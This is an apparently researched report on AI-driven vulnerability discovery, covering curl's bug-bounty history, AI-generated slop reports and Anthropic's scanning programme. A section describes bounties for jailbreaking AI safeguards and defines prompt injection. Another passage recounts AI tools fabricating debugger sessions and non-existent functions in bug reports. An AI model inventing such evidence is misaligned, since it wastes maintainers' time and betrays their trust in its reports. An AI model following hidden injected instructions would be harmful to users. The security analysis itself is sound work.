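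The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies fund to protect shared open-source code, stopped taking new submissions. HackerOne said that AI was increasing the discovery of flaws and had upset the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. The programme had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Paying finders more would only have added to the maintainers' backlog.

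The pause ended rewards for Node.js, whose volunteers have no bounty budget of their own. Node.js still accepts vulnerability reports, so its maintainers still have to triage and fix them, but without the money that attracted skilled bug hunters.

The grants committee of the cryptocurrency Zcash also closed its bug bounty, although it credited bounty hunters with finding important flaws. In *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program* (Zcash Community Grants Committee, 2026), the committee says it can no longer reward a "disclosure lottery" that takes engineers away from repairs. It is instead paying for professional audits and arranging access to an AI-assisted auditing tool. These will cost money even when they find nothing, but the committee can choose how many findings arrive at once.

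Comments below the announcement describe some of the risks. One bug hunter wrote that maintainers had accepted several of his reports but nobody could tell him who would decide on payment. A maintainer he quoted said the committee had never discussed the bounty's terms with them. Another commenter warned that people who get no reward for reporting a flaw may exploit it or sell it elsewhere.

### Bounties for breaking AI safeguards

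AI companies also pay people to attack their models. HackerOne (2025) reported that the number of organisations with AI in their bounty programmes had grown by 270% in a year, and that reports of prompt injection had risen by 540%. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, for instance to make it reveal a user's data. These bounties mostly protect a product and its users.

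Bounties on misuse safeguards instead target the training and filters that stop a model from helping its user do harm, such as building a biological weapon. A prompt that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak, and companies pay most for a universal jailbreak, which works on a set of forbidden questions. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could make GPT-5 answer ten questions about biology and chemistry with a single jailbreak. OpenAI selected participants from applicants and required them to keep their findings confidential.

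Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype filter system, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it without finding one. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week, with eight questions to get past. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000. That is about $15 for each of the estimated 3,700 hours that participants spent, which is very cheap for expert testing.

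These contests largely avoid the triage problem because the company sets the questions in advance. Software can grade most answers, so a thousand failed attempts take up computing time instead of a thousand hours of reading. Fixed questions also limit what the company learns, since a safeguard that blocks answers to eight or ten chosen questions may fail on others. Vetting and secrecy keep out independent researchers who want to publish.

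These bounties are less useful for open-weight models, because developers can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

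## The curl project, 2019 to 2026

Few software projects have documented the end of a bug bounty as openly as curl. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about almost every stage. AI-assisted reports overloaded his team in 2025, when most reports were worthless, and again in 2026, when most were good but there were far more of them.

curl is a free program for transferring data to and from internet addresses. Other software can do the same through its library, libcurl, so curl's code also runs in phones, cars, televisions, printers and game consoles. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. The code runs to about 176,000 lines of C, a language in which a small mistake in handling memory can let an attacker take over a machine.

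Seven people handle the security reports. In mid-2025 Stenberg was the only one who worked on curl full time. He wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that the others might have only three hours a week for it. No company or umbrella organisation owns the project. Firms pay for his full-time work by buying support contracts, and he wishes more of the companies that depend on curl would do the same.

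*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project handles a vulnerability report. The report arrives privately, and someone on the team answers within an hour on average. Triage usually involves several members and takes hours to days. If they confirm a vulnerability, they agree with the reporter on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and write a patch. They usually publish the details and the CVE with the next release.

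### What the bounty bought

The project began paying for vulnerabilities through HackerOne in April 2019. Rewards ran from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. According to Stenberg, the project had paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time the bounty closed. The average was about $1,150, almost exactly what Google had paid per Chrome flaw a decade earlier.

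The share of reports that described a real security flaw then fell from one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to an estimate by Stenberg reported by LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. AI slop began to arrive in quantity in late 2024. In the first half of 2025 it made up about 20% of submissions, while only about 5% of submissions were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", equally bad reports that he couldn't prove a machine had written.

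Three or four people assessed each report, usually spending half an hour each but sometimes as long as three hours. Even at half an hour per person, the team spent 30 to 40 hours for every real vulnerability it confirmed. Eight useless reports arrived in one week of July. A team member with three hours a week for curl could have helped to assess six of them, with no time left for other work on the project.

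### Anatomy of a fabricated report

In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines one of these reports in detail. The sender named a function in curl's code that supposedly contained the flaw and, as proof, included a session from gdb, a debugger that lets a programmer stop a program and inspect it. The session showed curl crashing, along with the contents of the processor's registers (its small internal stores of data) at that moment.

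The sender's AI had made up the debugger session and the register contents. The function did not exist, and the crash did not happen. In a genuine report, this would be strong evidence, because a crash shows that the program goes wrong and the registers can show whether an attacker controls what it does next.

Someone who knows curl well can search for the function's name in seconds. If the name is missing, the report could still be valid, because the function might have a new name or belong to another library that curl uses. A conscientious reviewer may therefore try to reproduce the crash and ask the sender for more information. In a talk covered by LWN, Stenberg said he had "wasted far too much time" on an early fabricated report.

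According to Slashdot's *Curl Battles Wave of AI-Generated False Vulnerability Reports*, a report on May 4, 2025 pushed him "over the limit". The report described a supposed flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol, and also cited non-existent functions. Another sender had accidentally left in part of the prompt, an instruction to "make it sound alarming".

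### Bans, shaming and the end of payments

Stenberg responded that month by requiring reporters to say whether they had used AI and making slop grounds for an instant ban. Those who admitted using AI could expect follow-up questions to prove that they understood the problem. OSnews quotes him as writing that the project was "effectively being DDoSed". He also published a list of the worst reports, which had 21 entries by July.

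None of this stopped the flood of invalid reports. A person hoping for $10,000 has little reason to admit to using AI, and anyone banned can open a new account. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send invalid reports, but that only deters people who have a reputation to lose. Public ridicule has little effect on someone using a pseudonym. Many of the senders also seemed to believe they were helping, so they wouldn't have thought a warning about slop applied to them.

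Stenberg considered a refundable fee for each report, like the deposits some bounty platforms now take. He thought it would slow people down but called it "rather hostile" for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money.

In one week of December 2025, the project received twelve submissions through HackerOne and confirmed none of them. The next month, Stenberg announced that bounty payments would end on January 31, 2026. His reasons included bad reports by humans and what he saw as a wish to find fault with curl rather than improve it. In documentation quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed incentives that led people to "make up" problems in bad faith. With AI, even a report very unlikely to earn a bounty had become worth sending.

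The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The move was a mistake because GitHub e-mailed the full text of each confidential report to the team, offered no way to publish rejected reports, and had no labels for marking slop. On March 1 the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

Reports fell after the bounty ended, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* was careful not to attribute the drop to the end of payments. Reporters also had to find a new address, and some slop had already turned up there. Within weeks the reports had changed so much that nobody could have separated the effect of ending payments from the effect of changing the address.

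### When the reports became good

AI began to find real flaws in curl while slop reports were still arriving in large numbers. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team sent the first valid report that Stenberg knew came from AI. Over the next two months the researcher Joshua Rogers, using the AI code analyser ZeroPath, and the security company Aisle sent long lists of suspected problems. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* counted 809 in total, of which the team confirmed and fixed about 15%, or roughly 120. Most were ordinary bugs. Few were complete false alarms, even among those the team chose not to fix.

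From March 2026, reports of this quality became normal. On April 3, in a remark quoted by Willison, Stenberg described a "plain security report tsunami" and said he was spending hours on it every day. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day on average, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The table compares spring 2026 with the first half of 2025, when reports arrived more slowly than they did later that year.

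| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | About 2 | About 7 |
| Share that were AI slop | About 20% | Almost none |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | About 5% | 15–16% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities a week | About 0.1 | About 1.1 |

Reports roughly tripled, but confirmed vulnerabilities rose about elevenfold, from one every ten weeks to one a week. In November 2026 Stenberg said that about 43% of reports were usually "just a bug", meaning an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. That leaves about 40% that identified neither, including duplicates and complaints about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. Slop has not vanished entirely, and one reporter was banned in August after his AI had, in Stenberg's words, "grossly misled" him.

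Ending payments didn't drive away as many useful reporters as Stenberg had feared. By November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the bounty had paid for in nearly seven years. Some skilled reporters may still have left, and better tools may have more than made up for their absence. But large numbers of good reports came in without any reward, so a project cannot count on stopping them by refusing to pay.

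### Why a good report takes longer

A reviewer can close a fabricated report once it is clear that the function it describes doesn't exist. A good report usually comes with a reproducer that makes curl misbehave, and the reviewer then has to decide whether the bug could harm anyone. According to Stenberg, AI is still poor at making that judgement, and so are human reporters.

AI tools tend to find flaws by trying strange combinations of curl's many options. Often no real application would use the combination, or the result would be so obviously wrong that a programmer would notice at once. To tell whether a report describes such a case, someone has to understand the fault, the documentation and how people use curl in practice. This is harder now that reports run to hundreds of lines and often explain the same thing several times, so Stenberg asks reporters to write a first paragraph themselves.

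One dispute shows how much work a correct but unimportant report can create. In late 2025 a researcher reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address whose name began with a dot. The team fixed the bug on December 8 but refused to issue a CVE. Such names are not allowed in the internet's naming system, so an attacker would normally need access to the victim's machine to exploit the bug.

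The researcher appealed to MITRE, the organisation that decides such disputes. MITRE contacted the curl team in February, May and June, and Stenberg sent much the same explanation each time. On June 24 MITRE agreed with him, more than six months after the team had fixed the bug.

When a vulnerability is confirmed, somebody has to write and test a patch, find out which version introduced the fault, describe it for users and agree on the details with the reporter. The patch itself is usually quick. As a hypothetical example, if the team spends six hours assessing each report and another eight on each confirmed vulnerability, seven reports a week with one confirmed would take 50 hours. Stenberg usually works 50 hours a week, and in May he was spending almost all his days on security reports.

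The two floods of reports also tired the team in different ways. In 2025 the team repeatedly had to tell people who had done no work, "this isn't real". In 2026 the reports deserved attention, and Stenberg wrote that he and his colleagues felt obliged to fix faults in software they had helped to put in devices everywhere. His wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and he worried about his teammates. Reviewing new features had largely stopped. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, mentions apologising to other contributors whose changes he had not got round to.

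Some people have advised Stenberg to ignore anything that involves AI. This would have saved a lot of time in 2025, but a year later it would have left about one known vulnerability a week unfixed. He says all of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent.

### What the AI scans found

In spring 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Stenberg accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation, but access was delayed and someone else scanned curl for him. The results arrived on May 6 and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that the documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

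Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He also wrote that modern AI tools are much better at finding flaws than older code analysers, and that any project using them for the first time will probably find a huge number. curl was an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with very few false alarms.

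Other scans soon found more flaws. In June a security engineer from the company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, apparently using OpenAI's models, and found 22 issues. The team was treating one of them as a vulnerability a week later, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the company Aisle with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than anyone else has found in curl. Aisle's engineers also did some of the repair work, contributing dozens of changes to the code. One scan by one model is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws are left, and who runs the tool and for how long may matter as much as the model.

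On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the most serious flaw, now known as CVE-2026-92392. She had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking important open-source code. It was the first high-severity flaw in curl since October 2023.

The flaw is a "use-after-free", in which a program frees a piece of memory but later uses it as if it still held the old contents. When curl uploads a file using HTTP/2, a malicious server can interrupt the transfer at the right moment, put its own data in the freed memory and get curl to run that data as code. For the attack to work, the victim must upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server, and the attacker must know in detail how the victim's copy of curl arranges its memory. The attacker also has room for only about 23 bytes of code. Stenberg thinks a crash is much more likely than a break-in, which is why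 the team didn't rate the flaw as critical.

The Mythos scan in May had covered HTTP/2 and reported no memory-safety flaws. Unless the fault entered the code later, that scan missed it. Within months of the scan, it was clear that AI still had more to find in curl.

The project enrolled in OSS Scanner in late October. On November 5 an automated e-mail announced 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

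| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong | 1 |

The e-mail called the 45 findings vulnerabilities, but only 11% were, slightly below the usual rate for curl's reports. However, 41 of them (91%) pointed to a real fault. The scanner is very good at finding mistakes but still poor at telling which ones matter to security, and that judgement is what takes the maintainers' time. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities is also a poor guide to their importance, since the single flaw from September mattered more to curl's users than the five from November together.

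Stenberg didn't regret enrolling. He reasoned that if the team had not asked for the scan, other people with similar tools would probably have found the same problems and reported them one by one.

### A month without reports

By mid-June the team had eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports during July, through HackerOne or by e-mail, though customers with support contracts would still get help. He acknowledged that attackers would probably keep working while the maintainers were on holiday, and said the maintainers would read about any emergency in August.

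The pause broke a rule that organisations assigning their own CVE numbers, as curl does, must answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg decided that the risk was small and that the body above curl in the CVE system could step in if necessary, but it did not need to.

One report reached Stenberg's private e-mail address during the pause, and he ignored it. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relief within days. They reviewed features they had neglected, improved the documentation and took time off. Several other projects followed curl's example. Commercial users didn't seem worried, since none bought a support contract to get help during the pause. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

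The team expected a rush when reporting reopened on August 3. The first report arrived after 30 minutes, but only seven came in that week, and the team confirmed one. At the spring rate, about 30 reports would have come in July, so most of those were never sent. Some reporters may have lost interest or turned to other software, and some of the missing reports would have been duplicates. But if the usual 15% were real, four or five vulnerabilities went unreported for at least a month, and nobody yet knows whether an attacker used any of them.

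The maintainers benefited from the rest, but the calm was short. Just before the release on September 2, they had to stop assessing reports for a few days to prepare it properly. They then returned to what Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, called an "extensive queue", most of it from Aisle, the company that had done most to make curl safer.

### A faster release

The curl team confirmed CVE-2026-92392 within hours of receiving the report, then had to decide how soon to publish a fix. Rushing might introduce new faults in billions of devices, but waiting would give others time to find the same flaw. The team shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six and released curl 8.23.0 on October 14, 29 days after the report.

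Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced the release a week ahead without describing the serious flaw. Paying customers and the people who package curl for Linux systems got the details early. The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, 18 of which Aisle had found. Waiting the extra weeks let the team ship all the fixes in one update, which saved work for everyone who had to install it. The compromise seems reasonable because the serious flaw was hard to exploit, but it would be harder to defend if attackers could exploit the flaw easily.

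### Working where attackers can read

The following weekend Stenberg tried to catch up with the queue while about ten new reports a day came in. The influx continued into the week and left thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting. On October 20 Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from October 26 the project would handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public on GitHub and keep only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity, so this made almost the entire workload public.

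He hoped more people would share the work on each report by judging whether the claim is right, checking the patch or tracing when the fault appeared. He did not expect each report to take less work overall. Whenever curl publishes a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. If they can see the fixes earlier, they might find those gaps before the release. Earlier access also lets Linux distributors start updating their own versions sooner.

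Attackers can read the reports too, which coordinated disclosure exists to prevent. Stenberg accepts that the change gives "bad people" slightly longer to exploit flaws, which puts users at more risk. The increase is limited because the team already put fixes for minor flaws into curl's public code as soon as they were ready, often weeks before a release. Attackers now also have the time before a fix exists, and a report that clearly labels the flaw and often includes a working demonstration.

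This argument depends heavily on the severity ratings. The team rates a flaw without knowing how each application uses curl, so one that is minor for most users could be serious for a few. An attacker might also combine several minor flaws. People have also warned that a researcher could post a serious flaw in public by mistake. Stenberg considers that unlikely, since reporters almost never understate what they have found.

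The team had discussed dismissing all low-severity reports. But if curl refuses to issue a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else may issue it. Stenberg instead intends to be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. This would also spare other people work, because every curl CVE prompts security teams around the world to run checks and updates.

AI-assisted code contributions have been rising too, and some contributors don't seem to understand what their tools have written. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, the project now lets each contributor have only two proposed changes open at once, whether or not they use AI. This rule limits how fast each person can submit work and, unlike the bans of 2025, doesn't require anyone to prove how the work was produced.

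It is too early to tell whether outsiders will take on much of the security work. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) invited anyone to comment on reports and challenge the team's verdicts. The first people to report in public tended not to mention security in their report titles, so the maintainers had to spot and label the possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic's e-mail with the 45 findings arrived two days after that invitation, and within two weeks the team had judged them all. The same e-mail listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed.

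## AI-scale vulnerability discovery and the repair backlog

The e-mail that listed 45 findings for curl was part of a much larger effort by Anthropic, which has scanned more than a thousand open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Anthropic publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities its models find, those it reports and those maintainers fix, and the number reported has grown far faster than the number fixed.

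### From candidate to patch

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to get flaws in important software fixed before attackers had models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain such software, ran the model on their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check most of that, because a company can patch its own products quietly. The open-source findings are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) tracks them on a public dashboard.

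A finding starts as a candidate, which is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produces. Usually one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Anthropic counts a report as acknowledged when the maintainer responds and as patched when a fix appears, even if the maintainer never replied.

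The table compares the November 2, 2026 dashboard with the May 22 counts, most of which come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Loss at this stage in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 83% of candidates not reviewed |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 6% of reviewed findings rejected |
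| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 69% of real findings not reported this way |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | 29% of reports unanswered |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 88% of reports unpatched |

By November, about 28,400 candidate vulnerabilities, three quarters of the total, had reached neither a reviewer nor a maintainer. About 4,100 more had passed review but had not gone out as reviewed reports. Some of these were already known or fixed, but Anthropic says it also has many confirmed bugs that it lacks the capacity to report.

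The reports that did go out had reached 680 projects by November, up from 281 in May. The number of reported flaws without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, even though the share patched rose from 6% to 12%. Over those 23 weeks, reports grew by about 149 a week and patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November.

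### How much of the backlog is delay

A growing programme will have a low patch rate even if every maintainer is prompt. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days. Suppose it sends 1,000 reports a month and maintainers patch each one exactly three months later. After four months they have received 4,000 reports and patched 1,000, a patch rate of 25%, without missing a deadline. Many of the reports in the November total were less than 90 days old.

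In May Anthropic gave this as one of three reasons for the small number of patches. It also suspected it was missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory and Anthropic then has to look for the change in the code. The third reason was that maintainers were overloaded, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Delay cannot explain all the missing patches. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22, more than five months before the November count. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those early reports, about 60% of them would still be unpatched. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later removed some reports from its totals as duplicates and may have missed some patches. Still, most of the 90-day periods had ended long before the November count.

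Anthropic also said in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover bugs already patched, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported, so it did not yet include the slow cases.

### The dispute over 217 fixes

A week after the November update, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In it, the researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". He adds that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes, and that it had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419.

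Both counts of fixes come from Anthropic. The dashboard's 629 covers every reported vulnerability for which a patch has appeared. Anthropic also publishes a ledger with one line per finding. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two in *Glasswing* and found 217 ledger lines marked "fixed". Each ledger entry begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets others check later that Anthropic had the finding when it said so. Anthropic adds the details only when the disclosure period ends, normally about 45 days after a patch, which may explain why the ledger is so far behind the dashboard.

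The choice of denominator matters even more than the choice of count:

| Count of fixes | As a share of all 37,966 candidates | As a share of the 5,087 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 217 (ledger) | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 (dashboard) | 1.7% | 12.4% |

The last column is the fairer test of maintainers, because they can't fix candidate vulnerabilities that nobody has sent them. The middle column fairly measures how much of the discovery has made anyone safer so far.

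VulnCheck also misreads the jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670. Garrity takes it as confirmation of his September warning that if findings sat too long, other people would find and fix the bugs first. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. If somebody else already knew of the bug, Anthropic lists the finding as withdrawn.

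Duplicate reports can take up maintainers' time. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic had sent out nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings by early October. The November dashboard shows 3,225, because Anthropic had since discovered that many of its reports described the same bugs and had stopped counting the duplicates. Maintainers had therefore probably received more than a thousand reports that no longer appear in the total, and may have spent an hour on each.

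Garrity has a stronger case when he questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are true positives. The figure covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic asks them to prioritise those that look most serious. It also counts duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because no attacker could reach the code. The model's severity ratings are even less reliable. Of 1,752 findings it rated high or critical, reviewers agreed that 91% were real but only 62% were that serious. A maintainer who uses these ratings to decide what to read first will often start with findings that are false or overrated.

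VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that its post ends by advertising its products. Anthropic sells both the models that find the vulnerabilities and a scanning tool for companies, so a large total is good publicity for it. It also decides what counts as a finding. Cornelißen has an interest too, because he runs a small AI scanning project that checks each finding by hand. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it reported to 15 projects.

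### Who checks the findings

By October Anthropic had concluded that human review was limiting its work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which skips the outside firms. Maintainers who enrol get an initial scan and a bundle of reports by e-mail, then further scans for new and previously missed flaws. Each report explains how to reproduce the problem and, where possible, how to fix it. Maintainers can specify which inputs an attacker might control and how they rate severity, so the scanner can in principle apply a project's own definition of a vulnerability.

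The scheme has sensible limits. Projects can pause the reports or leave, and no 90-day deadline applies unless Anthropic later confirms a finding through its ordinary process (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). But the service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws (Anthropic, 2026, *OSS Scanner*), so it doesn't help the projects in most trouble.

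Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 findings from an early version in 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates of a known issue or another finding, and one wrong. By comparison, only 11% of curl's 45 findings turned out to be vulnerabilities. The test covered only findings rated high or critical, whereas nearly all of curl's were rated low. Much of the difference may therefore come from minor findings, which take a maintainer as long to dismiss as to confirm.

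GitHub and its owner Microsoft took the opposite approach in a pilot called Codename MDASH, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a solution before anyone contacted the maintainers. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, according to a Taiwanese news report (商傳媒, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*, 2026).

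| Programme | Who checks a finding first | Reports | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure programme | Outside firms for 1,862, the maintainers for 3,225 | 5,087 | 629 |
| OSS Scanner | The maintainers | No separate count | No separate count |
| GitHub and Microsoft's pilot | GitHub and Microsoft staff | 99 | 55, of which 14 released |

The pilot's fix rate of 56%, against 12% for Anthropic, is a strong argument for checking first, but the comparison overstates the pilot's advantage. All six of its projects, including well-known ones such as ImageMagick and Express, had already received support from a GitHub security fund. Only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes had reached an official release. Anthropic's dashboard describes its 629 patches as fixes that maintainers have "created and released", and if that is true of all of them, the comparable rates are 14% for the pilot and 12% for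 Anthropic. However, the pilot was new, so its rate should rise.

This care also took time. The researchers spent about two days on each project. If that means two days of one person's time, seven people could cover Anthropic's 680 projects in about nine months. If it means two days of the whole team's time, they would need just over five years, and by then the code would have changed and they would have to start again.

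Still, somebody has to do this work, and it makes more sense for that to be the organisation that produced the findings. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 to 60 minutes before any repair could begin. Unlike most projects with two volunteers, a company that can afford to scan hundreds of projects can hire more reviewers.

### Burnout on the large projects

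Maintainers have to read and judge proposed code changes as well as security reports. The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about these changes. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that respondents estimated about one in four were low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three.

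"Low-quality or AI-generated" is an awkward category because plenty of AI-generated code is good. The figures are also estimates by the maintainers who feel the burden, so they are better evidence of how maintainers see their queue than of how much of it is bad.

Large projects reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, even though they ought to be able to spread the extra work over more reviewers. A project can have many contributors but few people with the right to approve a change, and a famous project attracts more strangers. Burnout was the top worry about AI-assisted work on large projects, while code quality was still the top worry on small ones.

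AI helps reviewers as well, and three in four maintainers already use it to vet submissions. Respondents who used AI said it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. Reviewers can still end up with more work. If contributors use the time they save to send twice as many changes, and each takes 40% less time to review, total review time rises to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times what it was.

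Small projects may be about to face the same problem with security reports. In *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, 2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. He says some now receive hundreds at once. Many senders can't answer a maintainer's questions because an AI agent did all the work.

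### Patches, money and legal duties

AI that can find a flaw can often propose a repair, and a report with a good patch is better than one without. How much time the patch saves depends on the work the maintainer has to do before using it. In the invented curl example, each report takes six hours to assess, one in seven is confirmed, and each real vulnerability takes eight more hours to repair. The average report therefore takes about seven hours. Halving the repair time saves only 8% of that, while halving the assessment time saves 42%.

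The result reverses when somebody else has already checked the findings. If a maintainer needs 45 minutes to understand a verified report and eight hours to fix the flaw, halving the repair time saves almost half the work. AI-written patches are therefore most useful when combined with the kind of screening that GitHub and Microsoft did. Someone who knows the code still has to read each patch, because a bad one can break the program for everybody who installs it.

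Organisations with paid staff can repair software quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Later in the year, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Many of those were probably much simpler than a flaw in a library, but the total is still far larger than the 629 open-source patches.

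Paying maintainers is the obvious way to close that gap, but much of the early support came as AI credits. 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026) recounts that Glasswing launched with $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models and $4 million in donations to open-source security, or $25 in credits for every dollar in cash. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced another $5.5 million in credits and funding for its own scheme. Credits don't compensate maintainers for their time. They can cover AI triage or draft patches, but they can equally cover more scanning, which makes the queue longer.

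Anthropic's $35 million fund is more in proportion to the problem. Split evenly among the 680 projects, it would give each about $51,000. If a maintainer costs $150,000 a year, that pays for one person for four months.

Working through the whole backlog might cost surprisingly little. At 14 hours each, the 4,458 unpatched reports would take about 62,000 hours, or 35 people working for a year, and cost roughly $5 million. Assessing the 28,400 untouched candidates at six hours each might add $14 million. These figures are very rough, but people who know the code are probably scarcer than money. A newcomer could need weeks to learn a library before fixing anything in it safely, and the one person who already knows it may not want to leave her current job.

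A shared security team could solve part of this problem by triaging reports for many small projects. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes an early attempt, which used a donation from Anthropic to scan the foundation's own projects. This work needs continuing funding, though. A security consultant quoted by ReversingLabs objects that one-off grants don't make a sustainable programme, and each new model will find flaws that the last one missed.

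The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for handling vulnerabilities in their products, including those in open-source components. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Volunteers who don't sell their software have no such duties. Under the Act's timetable, mandatory reporting of actively exploited flaws began in September 2026, and most other obligations follow in December 2027.

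This is fairer than leaving everything to volunteers, and the duty to share fixes could bring in engineers who already depend on the code. But the Act doesn't require any company to pay a maintainer. It could even add to the queue, because every manufacturer that finds the same flaw in a library has to report it.

### The race with attackers

Hidden software flaws used to be fairly safe from attackers because finding them took rare skill, but AI is eroding that protection. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which predates Mythos Preview, found a vulnerability in Firefox's JavaScript engine in twenty minutes. Anthropic expects other companies to develop models like Mythos Preview soon, and open-weight models could follow within about a year.

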